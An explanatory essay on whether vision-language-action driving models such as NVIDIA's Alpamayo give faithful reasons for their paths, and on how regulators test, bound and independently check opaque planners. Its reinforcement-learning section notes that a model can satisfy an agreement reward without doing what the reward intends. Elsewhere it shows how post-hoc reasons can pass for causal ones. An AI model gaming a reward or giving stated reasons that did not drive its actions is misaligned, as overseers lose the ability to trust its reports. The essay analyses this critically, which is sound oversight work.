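The formula contains both o and R. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that in every layer, the action expert can draw on the stored intermediate results for the images, the car's motion and the prompt, as well as for the written reason. The image of the cyclist can therefore change the path even if the text leaves her out, and the network can give the text little weight. In CW-Net, by contrast, the last step received only the concept scores. The path need not depend on the reason, even though Alpamayo always writes the reason first.

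### How NVIDIA labels causes

A model needs example explanations to learn to explain its driving. *Alpamayo-R1* finds three faults in earlier data sets: some explanations only advise caution, some mention irrelevant things such as sunny weather, and some refer to events that happened after the decision, because the annotator had watched the whole clip. NVIDIA designed its Chain of Causation data set to avoid these faults.

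Software first selects clips in which the driver made a clear decision. For a reaction such as braking, it marks a moment about half a second before the car began to respond. Annotators watch the two seconds before this moment and note anything that could have influenced the decision. On the street with the vans, this would be the cyclist and the opening door. They then watch the next six seconds and choose what the driver did from a fixed list of seven decisions about speed, such as yielding, and eight about position, such as moving over within the lane. Finally, they write a sentence explaining the decision using only what they noted in the first two seconds and, where relevant, the route or a traffic rule. Another annotator checks every label, and experienced auditors recheck 10 to 20 per cent.

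People supply or verify only about a tenth of the data. A vision-language model such as GPT-5 labels the rest by following similar steps, and it also receives the car's later path to help it identify the decision. The version in the paper has 700,000 video segments. To check the labels, the team had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples, and its answers matched human evaluators' answers 92 per cent of the time. The structured labels scored 132.8 per cent higher than free-form ones for cause and effect.

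The "cause" in such a label is the reason an annotator infers for a human driver's action from video, without consulting the driver. A model trained on these labels learns which reason a sensible person would give for a manoeuvre in that kind of scene. The resulting explanations are better than irrelevant remarks, but the labels don't depend on what the network computes when it chooses a path.

### What reinforcement learning rewards

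*Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that imitating the labels is not enough, because the model may name causes that are not in the scene and its text may contradict its path. In one example, the text gave the correct plan of stopping at a stop sign and then driving on, but the path stopped halfway and never resumed.

NVIDIA therefore adds a stage of reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers for the same scene, each with a text and a path, and training makes answers with a reward above the group's average more likely. The reward has three parts. A large reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, grades the text from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the label. A simple program checks whether the text and path agree. It converts the path into basic movements, such as gentle braking or steering left, extracts the intended behaviour from the text, and gives 1 if the two match in both speed and direction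 and 0 otherwise. The third part penalises paths that stray from the human driver's, hit something or change acceleration abruptly.

The team tested these rewards on a small version of the model with 0.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Path error | Grade for the text (0–5) | Agreement of text and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| + reward for the text | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
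| + reward for agreement | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + reward for safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

The second row shows the risk of judging a driving model by its explanations. Rewarding the text alone made the reasons much better, but the path matched them less often and strayed slightly further from the human's path. The reward for agreement fixed most of this. If the agreement score is the average of the ones and zeros, text and path still contradicted each other in about one answer in six after full training. The true figure may be higher, because the team measured agreement with the same rule it had used as a reward, and a model can learn to satisfy a rule without doing what the rule was meant to encourage.

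### Versions 1.5 and 2 Super

NVIDIA renamed the model Alpamayo 1 in January 2026. According to the project's code page, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1*, the released version with 10 billion parameters had not been trained with reinforcement learning and was not a complete driving system. Version 1.5, released in March, added reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) adds that version 1.5 accepts commands such as "turn left in 200m", works with different numbers of cameras and answers questions about a scene.

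Alpamayo 2 Super, released in August, combines a vision-language model of 32 billion parameters with an action expert of 2.3 billion. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) reports training on about 115,000 hours of video and 3.7 million Chain of Causation texts. The model takes in views from all sides of the car. It can name its intended manoeuvre, such as yielding or stopping, and draw a box around an object it mentions, so a reviewer can see, for example, which of two cyclists the text refers to.

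NVIDIA describes the full model as a teacher from which manufacturers can train compact models for the car's onboard computer. The full model is not meant to run in a car. NVIDIA also suggests using its paths and reasons to evaluate the compact models' output. This complicates the promise that the model can explain its driving, because an engineer who does this is reading the reasons of a different network from the one that drives the car.

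### Reasoning and better driving

On its promotional pages, NVIDIA describes the model's reasoning as traces that "mirror human thought processes" and says that the model explains its decisions to enable safety auditing. These statements combine three claims: that reasoning improves the driving, that the text describes the scene correctly, and that the text states what caused the path. Each could be true without the others. For instance, training on explanations might improve a network's driving even if the text it generates has no effect on the path, and a correct description of the street might have no effect on the steering.

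The makers have tested the claim about driving most thoroughly. *Alpamayo-R1* compares models trained on paths alone with models trained on both reasons and paths, all built from the same base model.

| Test | Paths only | Reasons and paths |
|---|---|---|
| Path error, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.971 m | 0.955 m |
| Path error, 3 billion parameters | 0.976 m | 0.908 m |
| Path error in hard scenes, 0.5 billion, route given | 0.994 m | 0.868 m |
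| Simulated drives that left the road | 17 ± 3% | 11 ± 2% |
| Simulated drives with a close encounter | 4 ± 3% | 3 ± 2% |
| Kilometres between events | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
| Same, only encounters where the car was at fault | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

The improvement is largest in the hard scenes, as expected from the argument about rare situations. About half of the improvement also appeared in a model that learned to name its manoeuvres without giving reasons. The path errors come from open-loop tests in which the model produces six paths and only the path closest to the human driver's is scored. A car can follow only one path, and the error for the most likely one was about two metres, as shown in the earlier table.

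The closed-loop results come from 75 simulated drives of 20 seconds each, in which the other traffic follows its recorded movements and doesn't react to the car. The drop in drives that left the road is reasonably convincing. The 25 per cent reduction in close encounters reported in the abstract is a fall from roughly three drives to two, and the score that counts only the car's own faults barely changed. NVIDIA also drove a test car through city traffic without human intervention, though the paper gives no mileage.

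These comparisons don't show whether the model needs to write anything while it drives. The reasons might help only during training, by teaching the network what matters in a scene. *Counterfactual VLA* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, from a related model that criticises its own plan. The model first lists its intended manoeuvres for the next 6.4 seconds, such as keeping its speed and then turning right. It can then write a critique of this list and a revised version before it draws the path. To create training examples, the team looked for scenes where the model's own list led to a poor path and the correct list led to a better one, and had a larger model write down what was wrong with the model's list.

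Compared with a model that outputs only paths, the error fell by 17.6 per cent and collisions with the recorded traffic by 20.5 per cent. Peng and colleagues then tested what produced the improvement in the first version of the model. A model that lists manoeuvres but never criticises them had an error of 0.841 metres. The new model, which wrote a critique in about 15 per cent of scenes, had an error of 0.765. When the team prevented it from writing critiques, the error was 0.790, so about two thirds of the gain remained without critiques during driving. Another model, trained on the same selected scenes with the critiques deleted, had an error of 0.791.

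Most of the gain therefore seems to come from extra practice on hard scenes. The critiques somewhat improved the best of the six paths, but the average of all six was slightly better when the model could not write them. Forcing it to write one in every scene raised the error to 0.932. This shows that more text can make the driving worse, though it is not quite a fair test of reasoning, because training had taught the model not to write critiques in easy scenes.

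The approach has nevertheless spread. *Intend, Reflect, Refine* (2026) places this model in a growing group of models that revise their own plans or learn from diagnosed failures. It also describes FSDrive, which replaces text-only reasoning with generated images of the future scene because images preserve spatial detail better.

### Correct descriptions

Moderate evidence, mostly from the makers' own measurements, supports the claim that the text describes the scene correctly. On LingoQA, NVIDIA reports a score of 79.2 for Alpamayo 2 Super, compared with 74.2 for version 1.5, 72.2 for a general model of similar size (Qwen3-VL) and 56.0 for the older GPT-4o. On an internal test, the boxes the model drew around objects overlapped with the annotators' boxes by 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for Qwen3-VL. The model can usually locate the objects it names, which makes false descriptions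 easier to catch.

Alpamayo 2 Super is less impressive on NVIDIA's benchmark for reasoning about unusual driving scenes, where it scores 0.433, only a little above version 1.5 (0.414) and below GPT-5.5 (0.502). Its supporters want reasoning most for these scenes. The threefold increase in size also barely changed the path error, which fell from 0.916 to 0.911 metres, although the closed-loop simulation score rose from 1.37 to 1.50.

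### Reasons that produced the path

GPT-5.5 scored highest on that benchmark without planning a path for any car. A model can therefore score well for reasoning even if its reasons have no connection to a path, so a high score isn't evidence that Alpamayo's text reports the cause of its driving.

One of NVIDIA's instructions for Alpamayo 2 Super illustrates the same gap. The model can label driving data with reasons, and it normally receives the car's later path to do so. When no recording of that path exists, NVIDIA shows developers how to have the model generate a path, feed it back as if a driver had driven it, and then ask for the reasons. These reasons come after the path, so they cannot have caused it. But they link decisions to causes just as reasons written beforehand do, so a reader would have trouble telling the two apart.

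The agreement score is closer to what the engineer needs, but it only compares the stated manoeuvre with the path. If the text gives the cyclist as the reason for slowing down, but the network slowed because the vans narrow the road, the program still awards a 1 because both the text and the path include braking. It would also award a 1 if the text said to move left around the cyclist and the path did so, whether the car passed her with 40 centimetres to spare or 1.5 metres, so the near miss could have received full marks.

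Peng and colleagues showed in one experiment that the model's path depends on its words. When they replaced the model's own list of manoeuvres with the correct one and left the video unchanged, the error fell from 0.841 to 0.483 metres. The correct list came from the human driver's recorded path, so it revealed part of the answer, but the model had to use the words to benefit from it. The finding applies to words such as "decelerate" but not to the reason for decelerating, and *Alpamayo-R1* reports no comparable replacement of its reasons.

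An engineer could test whether the written reason affects the driving by replaying the video of the street, replacing the reason about the cyclist and the opening door with one about a clear road, and having the action expert draw the path again from several random starts. If the car hangs back just as before, the original reason did not cause it to. Outside researchers have since begun to test Alpamayo's reasoning.

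## The view that a black box is acceptable if its behaviour is bounded and tested

People who would judge a driving model by how it drives don't need to know whether the reasons it writes are its true ones. An examiner decides whether to license a human learner by watching them drive, without examining their brain. The law also sets limits on speed and alcohol, and the police and courts deal with people who later drive badly. Supporters of this view would similarly accept a network that nobody can interpret, provided there are limits on where and when it may drive, tests of how it drives there, and monitoring once it is in traffic.

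The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes how Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies worked together to turn the driving examiners' assessment framework into a set of skills for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems. It would compare them with a driver good enough to be admitted to examiner training.

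The law of negligence offers another precedent. Route Fifty's *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?* (2022) describes Donoghue v Stevenson, in which a woman found a decomposing snail in her ginger beer. In the article's account, the manufacturer was negligent because his bottling process was unsafe, even though nobody expected him to predict how snails behave. The law can likewise hold a carmaker responsible for its risk management, testing and audits, even if the carmaker can't foresee everything its network will do.

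Tests of behaviour also work for every design, from a modular stack to a VLA, and they measure what matters to other road users. Britain's Highway Code tells drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph. An assessor who measures a gap of 40 centimetres knows that the car has failed without knowing what happened inside the network. Explanations themselves need checking. CW-Net's concept classifier was right in fewer than one in four of its detections, and Alpamayo's text did not match its path in about one answer in six.

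### What a driving test can't show about a network

A British driving test lasts only about 40 minutes, but an examiner can conclude a lot from it because she knows how people work. She can assume that a learner who gives a cyclist plenty of room beside a red van will do the same beside a white one, and that a learner who brakes for a child has seen the child. She has no such knowledge about a neural network, which may have learned to brake for something that tends to appear with children.

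In the CW-Net test with the cyclist, an examiner would have passed the car, although the backup did the braking, not the planner. A defender of testing could reply that the car as a whole did stop, and that engineers could have found the fault by switching off the backup on a closed course. Both replies are fair, but the second assumes that the testers know enough about how the system works inside to choose which part to switch off.

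Another difference came up when the British government asked for evidence on its safety principles in 2025. The department's summary of the responses, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), reports a concern that automated vehicles may vary less in their behaviour than people do, and so might be consistently wrong in certain scenarios. A driver who habitually passes too close endangers the cyclists on his own routes, whereas the same fault in a network is present in every car that runs that version of the software.

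### A safety case for a learned planner

For these reasons regulators don't rely on a driving test alone, but also ask the manufacturer for a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to be put on the market. A safety case contains claims about the car's safety, evidence in the form of test results and records, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. A much simplified safety case for a learned planner, with invented figures, might look like this.

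| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The car drives itself only in suitable conditions. | It checks rain, light and location, and stops safely when one of them leaves the permitted range. | Tests at the edge of each range |
| In these conditions the planner gives cyclists enough room. | It did so in the tests, and the tests covered everything that affects how much room it gives. | 400,000 simulated passes, 500 on a track, 60,000 km on roads |
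| If the planner fails, the car still avoids a collision. | A separate system checks each path and can brake. | Tests with deliberately bad paths |
| The company finds and corrects the remaining faults. | Cars report incidents, and engineers retest every new version. | Audits and records of past corrections |

Opacity weakens the second claim most, because the argument for it depends on the tests having covered everything that affects how much room the planner gives. Suppose the company tests five values for each of eight factors, such as the light, the colour of the van and the angle of the door. At 20 seconds each, the 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations take about 2,170 hours of simulated driving, which a large company can easily run.

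The tests can miss a ninth factor that nobody thought of, such as a reflection in the van's rear window. In a modular stack, engineers can at least rule out a direct effect on the planner, because it receives a list of objects that has no field for reflections. In an end-to-end model, any part of the image might affect the path. The company then knows how the planner behaved in 390,625 combinations, but has to assume that the real street resembles one of them in every respect that affects the network's output.

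Engineers can make this assumption safer without interpreting the network. If they test on a random sample of real streets, unlisted factors will appear about as often as they do in normal driving, though rare ones will probably still be missing. A trustworthy explanation would also help by showing that the gap depends on the cyclist and the door and hardly at all on reflections. The safety case would then need evidence that the explanation is faithful, and a concept score whose label is doubtful would add little.

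Opacity also makes the safety case harder to keep up to date. In conventional software, engineers can often trace which functions a change affects and retest those. Retraining a network can shift every weight, so a planner that gets better at handling opening car doors may get worse at roundabouts. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, a UN document on AI in vehicle safety systems states that regulated safety systems don't learn while they are in use. A retrained model counts as a new version, which has to be verified, validated and assessed again before a controlled update.

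Some respondents in Britain had a more basic objection to relying on manufacturers' safety cases without enough independent scrutiny. They compared this unfavourably with how drivers are licensed and medicines are regulated. The comparison with the driving test therefore also counts against the black-box view as governments apply it, because a manufacturer has far more control over its test than a learner driver does. It chooses the claims, runs most of the tests and knows the system far better than the official who reads the safety case.

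### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved two sets of rules for automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate agreement, whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

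The draft UNECE rules on automated driving systems follow the black-box view closely. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass marks. The general standard is that the system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

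A safety management system is the set of procedures a company uses to find and control risks, from design until the last car leaves the road. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that this system must be audited. An auditor can do this without looking inside the network, for example by asking who decides whether a reported near miss leads to a software change, and whether that person can stop a release.

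The validation combines simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). These methods make up for each other's weaknesses. A simulator can open a van door in front of a cyclist a hundred thousand times, but the simulated cyclist may not swerve as a real one does. On a track, engineers can open a real door beside a dummy and check whether the car reacts as it did in the simulator, but only in a few variations. Road tests involve real cyclists, but dangerous moments are rare. Because so much depends on the simulator, the rules set criteria for its credibility. After approval, manufacturers must monitor their cars' performance and report on it, and the cars must store safety-relevant data.

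Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News expected its entry into force to take about a month, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, so it can enter into force in late January 2027 at the earliest.

The summaries by GlobalAutoRegs and UN News list no duty to explain individual decisions. The drafters did discuss AI, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2025) lists a working paper that clarified a statement in the draft about its use. An earlier draft of guidance on AI in vehicles, discussed in 2023 and also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, recommended validating AI systems before deployment and requiring renewed certification for updates that significantly change certified functions. Under these recommendations, AI would be tested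 and controlled like the rest of the car.

According to the proposal for a UN working group on AI, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, manufacturers present vehicles in which AI performs safety-critical functions, but approval authorities have no frame of reference for auditing how the AI was developed. This is awkward for rules that rely on audits, because an auditor needs expertise to judge whether 400,000 simulated passes support a claim about cyclists, whereas someone who knows little about neural networks can apply a pass mark.

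The draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) is meant to clarify the requirements, give guidance on evidence and help authorities in different countries apply the rules in the same way. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group has asked for permission to prepare at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. Those amendments could still add a requirement about explanations.

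### The European Union

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that run on a fixed route between two hubs, and cars that park themselves in predefined car parks. The manufacturer sets the operational design domain, and the system must recognise conditions such as rain, fog, light and road type. When it reaches the edge of its domain, it must bring the vehicle to a safe stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that limit, a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h stops in just under three seconds and about 15 metres.

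Such a boundary can't exclude the hazard on the street with the vans. On a dry afternoon on an ordinary road in the approved area, every listed condition is met, and the car is still within its domain when a door opens beside a cyclist. The car has to handle this, and the regulation requires anticipation when a critical situation with a cyclist or pedestrian could become imminent. The safety case relies on the scenario tests, its weak step, to show whether the planner can do this.

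The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer chooses the acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, careful human driving and the state of the art, and the test targets follow from these criteria.

Two provisions come close to requiring an explanation. The manufacturer must document the "means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined", where ADS stands for automated driving system. For a learned model, a description of the training might satisfy this. The car must also record certain events, such as a collision or a safe stop, with the "reason for the occurrence, as appropriate". A code for heavy rain would probably be enough. In the version published in 2022, the near miss with the cyclist need not appear in this record, because the car neither collided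 nor braked in an emergency, and lane changes must be stored only if such an event follows within 30 seconds.

In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules and removed the limit on the number of vehicles for automated valet parking, as Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports. According to the recitals, reproduced by Europalov, these systems operate in parking areas at very low speed and must meet added requirements for safety performance and selected test scenarios. An opaque network should be easier to accept in cases like this, because a company can test more of what might happen in a narrow domain and an error does little harm.

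Simmons & Simmons' *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's overview, also treats the EU's AI Act as relevant to self-driving cars. The act's effect on them is mostly indirect because, as adopted in 2024, it exempts vehicles under type-approval law from most of its direct duties. However, the Commission must take the act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when writing new vehicle rules. One of these requirements is that users can interpret a system's output. The act therefore doesn't oblige carmakers to provide explainability now, but it gives the Commission a reason to raise it later.

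### Great Britain

The British government considered explainability but left it out of its draft statement of safety principles, published in June 2026. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs authorisation before it may drive itself, and the transport secretary must decide whether it can do so safely and legally. The draft is meant to guide this decision and sets the standard at careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport regards this as higher than the standard of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

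All but a few of the ten principles describe how the vehicle should behave. It should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, respond to hazards early, adapt to road and weather, behave predictably, interact safely with vulnerable road users and emergency services, and drive itself only within the limits of its design. It should also improve safety for everyone and suit the country it drives in. Predictable behaviour includes acting in ways that other road users understand, so a cyclist should be able to anticipate the car's next move, but nobody has to explain that move to her afterwards.

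The department chose a standard based on conduct partly because people in six workshops readily described careful driving as a set of behaviours and seldom in terms of statistics. It rejected a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions, because early fleets will be too small to prove it had been met and because collision figures are available only after authorisation. It then takes a large step in considering that, if a vehicle shows the behaviours of careful and competent drivers, automated vehicles collectively will be as safe as those drivers. That inference is reasonable for a person, but for a network it again depends on whether the tests contained whatever the network responds to.

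The department decided not to make principles for explainability, cyber resilience or the ability to drive without human monitoring. The paper states that cyber resilience and explainability are "best dealt with elsewhere". It names the document that sets out the government's approach to cyber security, but names none for explainability. The exclusion fits the purpose of the statement, which is to help decide whether a vehicle can drive safely, but it leaves open where explainability will be dealt with.

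The 2025 responses don't establish how much support this had. Of the 61 people and organisations that answered the question, 61 per cent agreed with the government's approach, 26 per cent disagreed and 13 per cent didn't know. The question covered all the excluded subjects together, so the 26 per cent includes anyone who only wanted a principle on cyber resilience. Those who wanted a principle on explainability mostly cited public trust. They wrote that people need to understand why a vehicle behaved as it did, and that leaving explainability out could weaken ethical oversight and make fairness harder to ensure.

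These reasons are weaker than one they could have given, because the studies of displays in cars showed that an explanation can raise trust without helping anyone predict a failure. The gap in the safety case is a better reason, since a faithful account of what the planner responds to would show the authority which tests are missing. The final statement needs Parliament's approval, and the department expects the wider framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

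### The United States

At the federal level, the United States has so far moved towards safety cases through guidance. Its representative told the UN working party that the country was proud of the global regulation and would publish the draft for public comment. In October 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, presented possible chapters for its planned guidance on automated driving to the UN drafting group. The chapters include the safety case, the safety management system, testing, behavioural skills and data reporting, but none is devoted to explaining decisions (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, so leaving out the safety case would not in itself break a federal rule.

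### Oversight and liability

Some critics think that courts and regulators need explanations after a crash. *Explanations for Lawyers* proposes research into what kinds of explanation lawyers need in litigation over autonomous systems, because much of these systems' decision-making can be hidden. A University of York text on autonomous vehicles argues that a record of the road users and signs the car observed, and of the rules it acted on, can serve as evidence of what caused an accident. Even Route Fifty, which argues that a manufacturer can be judged by its process, maintains that courts and insurers need to know what is inside the black box.

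The argument is strongest on causation. Suppose the car had hit the cyclist. She might show that the company carelessly failed to test its planner with opening doors, but in a negligence claim she would usually also have to show that this carelessness led to her injury. The company could reply that the planner had reacted correctly to the door and that a dirty sensor caused the collision. If nobody can tell what the planner reacted to, she may lose even though the company was at fault.

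She may not need a readable network, however. An expert could replay the recorded sensor data with the door closed, or with a clean image, and see whether the path changes. This would give direct evidence about the cause without looking inside the model. But she would need the recording, the exact software version and a way to run it, all of which the company holds. A right of access may therefore be more useful to her than a concept layer. The law could also put the burden of proof on the company, which would then have its own reasons to find out how its planner works.

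Regulators have a different problem, because they have to decide about cars that haven't crashed yet. They can order any number of tests, but they learn little from a failed test if the company can only promise to retrain. Requiring explainability would help them only if the requirement were specific. Guidance published by the University of York finds existing rules, such as the "right to explanation" in EU data protection law, too general to set requirements for autonomous driving. A useful rule might require the company to name the factors that change how much distance a planner keeps from cyclists, and to prove their effect by experiment. This would go beyond testing the car's behaviour without prescribing a particular design.

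### Learning on public roads

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, accepts that regulators had to respond somehow to systems they can't fully inspect. He identifies three changes in the EU's 2022 regulation. Operational design domains restrict where the systems may drive, scenario tests assess the behaviour of the whole system rather than the mechanisms of its components, and a shift towards road tests and surveillance after sale removes the boundary between testing and use. He objects that type approval never resolves the uncertainties and risks, and that the authorities keep adjusting rules and technology once the cars are on the market, which makes the public subjects of an endless experiment.

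Eriksson builds on the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who distinguished three reasons why an algorithm can be opaque: its owner keeps it secret, outsiders lack the expertise to understand it, or it is too complex for anyone to follow. He adds a fourth, which is that some behaviour emerges only when a system interacts with an open physical environment. This supports his criticism, since no laboratory can reproduce the street, but it also means that an explainable model wouldn't solve the problem. Even if engineers could read every step of the planner, they would still have to find out on the road how cyclists behave once they have got used to cars that always give way.

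Defenders of monitoring reply that other safety fields learn in the same way. Medicines regulators keep collecting side-effect reports after approval, because a trial with a few thousand patients will usually miss a reaction that affects one in 50,000. Doctors have prescribed lithium for decades without agreeing on how it works. Several British respondents named aviation and rail as models for sharing safety data, and many supported investigations that look for causes without assigning blame. Respondents also cited a study for the Department for Transport which found that new drivers, who also learn on public roads, become significantly safer in the months after their driving test.

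Monitoring also suits large fleets. At the invented rate of one bad pass in 40,000 encounters with cyclists beside parked vans, a person who has two such encounters a day would make one bad pass about every 55 years on average. A fleet of 2,000 cars, each with 20 encounters a day, would average one a day. The company could find the fault within a week and correct it in every car, which no authority can do with human drivers.

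This only works if someone notices the failure. A vehicle that passes a cyclist at 40 centimetres causes no damage, and the cyclist may not complain. Some British respondents wanted the law to require near-miss reports, partly because the vehicles' own systems might not capture every near miss. A number of industry respondents thought near misses were neither useful nor practical for judging performance. The critics have the better case here, because if companies report only collisions, the fleet has to injure people before the authorities learn what they could have learned earlier from the logs.

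The comparison with other fields also has limits. Cyclists beside a robotaxi haven't consented to the risk, as patients in a drug trial have. When an aircraft crashes, investigators can often trace the accident to a part or a procedure, which airlines worldwide then change. A company with an opaque planner may learn that its car passes too close to opening doors and still not know why. It can add recordings of opening doors to the training data, retrain and test again. But if a reflection misled the network, the new version may pass every test with doors and still fail when it meets another reflection, such as one in a shop window.

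## The view that independent checks should surround the model

An independent check could stop both bad passes without anyone knowing about the reflections. If a rule requires at least 1.5 metres between the car and a cyclist, a planned path that leaves 40 centimetres breaks it, whether a van's window or a shop window misled the network. Similarly, a fuse cuts off the current before anyone knows which appliance is faulty.

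Supporters of this view leave the model opaque and check its plans against a separate set of rules before the car acts on them. The rules may fill a few pages, while the network has billions of weights, so engineers can test the rules thoroughly and sometimes prove what they guarantee. The rules also stay the same when the company retrains the network. The weakest claim in the safety case is that the tests covered everything that affects how much room the planner leaves. The rules let the company try to show instead that the car notices every gap that is too small while it still has time to act. Waymo calls the separate layer that checks its planned paths non-negotiable for driverless service at scale.

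Some checks reject the model's planned path if it breaks a rule. Others look for signs that the model cannot handle the situation, such as an unfamiliar image, so that the car can slow down before the model plans a bad path.

### A fallback with a guarantee

When the model's path breaks a rule, the car needs a fallback. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a way to provide one, called the simplex architecture. The driving model is the main controller, and a much simpler baseline controller stands by with a fixed response, such as braking. A decision module gives control to the baseline controller when the car violates a safety condition, and returns it to the model only once the car meets the condition by a margin. Without that margin, control could switch back and forth several times a second.

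The condition has to fail early enough for the baseline controller to prevent a collision. A rule against touching the car ahead would be useless, because the car breaks it only when it crashes. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) provides conditions that fail in time. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology, and presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They start from five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take the right of way by force, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

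For the rule about hitting someone from behind, they calculate a safe following distance from the worst case they consider reasonable. The car ahead suddenly brakes hard. The following car keeps accelerating during its response time and then brakes only moderately until it stops. The distance it needs is

d = [ v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2·b) − w² / (2·B) ]₊

Here v is the following car's speed, w is the speed of the car ahead and ρ is the response time. The following car's maximum acceleration is a, and the least braking it will apply is b. B is the hardest braking assumed for the car ahead. The small plus sign means a negative result counts as zero. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the parts add up as follows.

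| Part of the formula | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Travelled in the response time at the starting speed | 20 × 0.5 | 10 m |
| Added by accelerating in that time | ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 0.25 m |
| Braking distance from 21 m/s | 21² ÷ 8 | 55.1 m |
| Braking distance of the car ahead | 20² ÷ 16 | −25 m |
| Safe distance | | 40.4 m |

At this speed, the safe distance is a gap of about two seconds. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that when the gap is larger, the car may accelerate and brake at any rate within its limits, so the network is free to drive. Once the gap is smaller, the car must carry out a predefined manoeuvre, which RSS calls the proper response. Here that means braking by at least 4 metres per second squared once the response time is over.

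Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always responds in this way never hits the car ahead, provided that the assumptions hold and nobody reverses. Before any collision there must be a moment when the gap first becomes too small. At that moment there is still just enough room for the response, so the car either regains the safe distance or stops without contact. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too small. The proof makes no assumption about how the planner works, so it holds even for a network that nobody understands, as long as the response takes over.

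On the street with the vans, the formula with the same values gives a safe distance of 23 metres for a car at 40 km/h behind a cyclist at 15 km/h. She is 25 metres ahead, so the car has less than a third of a second before it must begin to respond. To overtake her, it needs enough room to the side. RSS also defines a safe sideways distance, and treats the situation as dangerous only when the car is too close both lengthwise and sideways.

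The guarantee depends on the chosen values. If the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared on a wet road, the 40.4 metres in the table should be almost 59. If engineers instead assume no limit on how hard the car ahead can brake, the distance becomes 65 metres, and other drivers will keep moving into the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between covering more real situations and driving usefully, and they want regulators to set the values. An advantage of this approach is that an inspector can dispute the four values, which nobody can do with billions of weights.

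The proof also has a narrower conclusion than "the car is safe". A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot ensure that the cars around it won't hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident, and their rules assign responsibility when one happens. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, treats a mathematical proof of safety for automated driving as the ultimate goal and discusses what the method still needs to reach it.

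### Waymo, NVIDIA and Mobileye

Waymo's validation layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. But Waymo describes the layer as AI-based, using techniques such as reinforcement learning. A learned checker may detect dangers that nobody has written a rule for, but it loses part of the original advantage, because engineers can't prove what it will do and have to test it much as they test the driving model.

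It is also unclear how independent the validation layer is. Waymo calls it separate, but *AI driver learns in simulated environments*, a forum post that reproduces part of Waymo's description, states that one component of the main model both generates the car's trajectories and produces signals for validating them. If the layer relies heavily on those signals, an error in that component could spoil both the trajectory and the check.

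Whatever its design, such a layer can produce a record of near misses that the previous view lacked, because each path it rejects is one the car would otherwise have driven. A company that counts and studies these rejections can find a dangerous pattern in its model's planning without waiting for complaints or crashes. It should do so, because a check that silently corrects the planner also hides the planner's faults, as the rule-based backup did in the CW-Net test with the cyclist.

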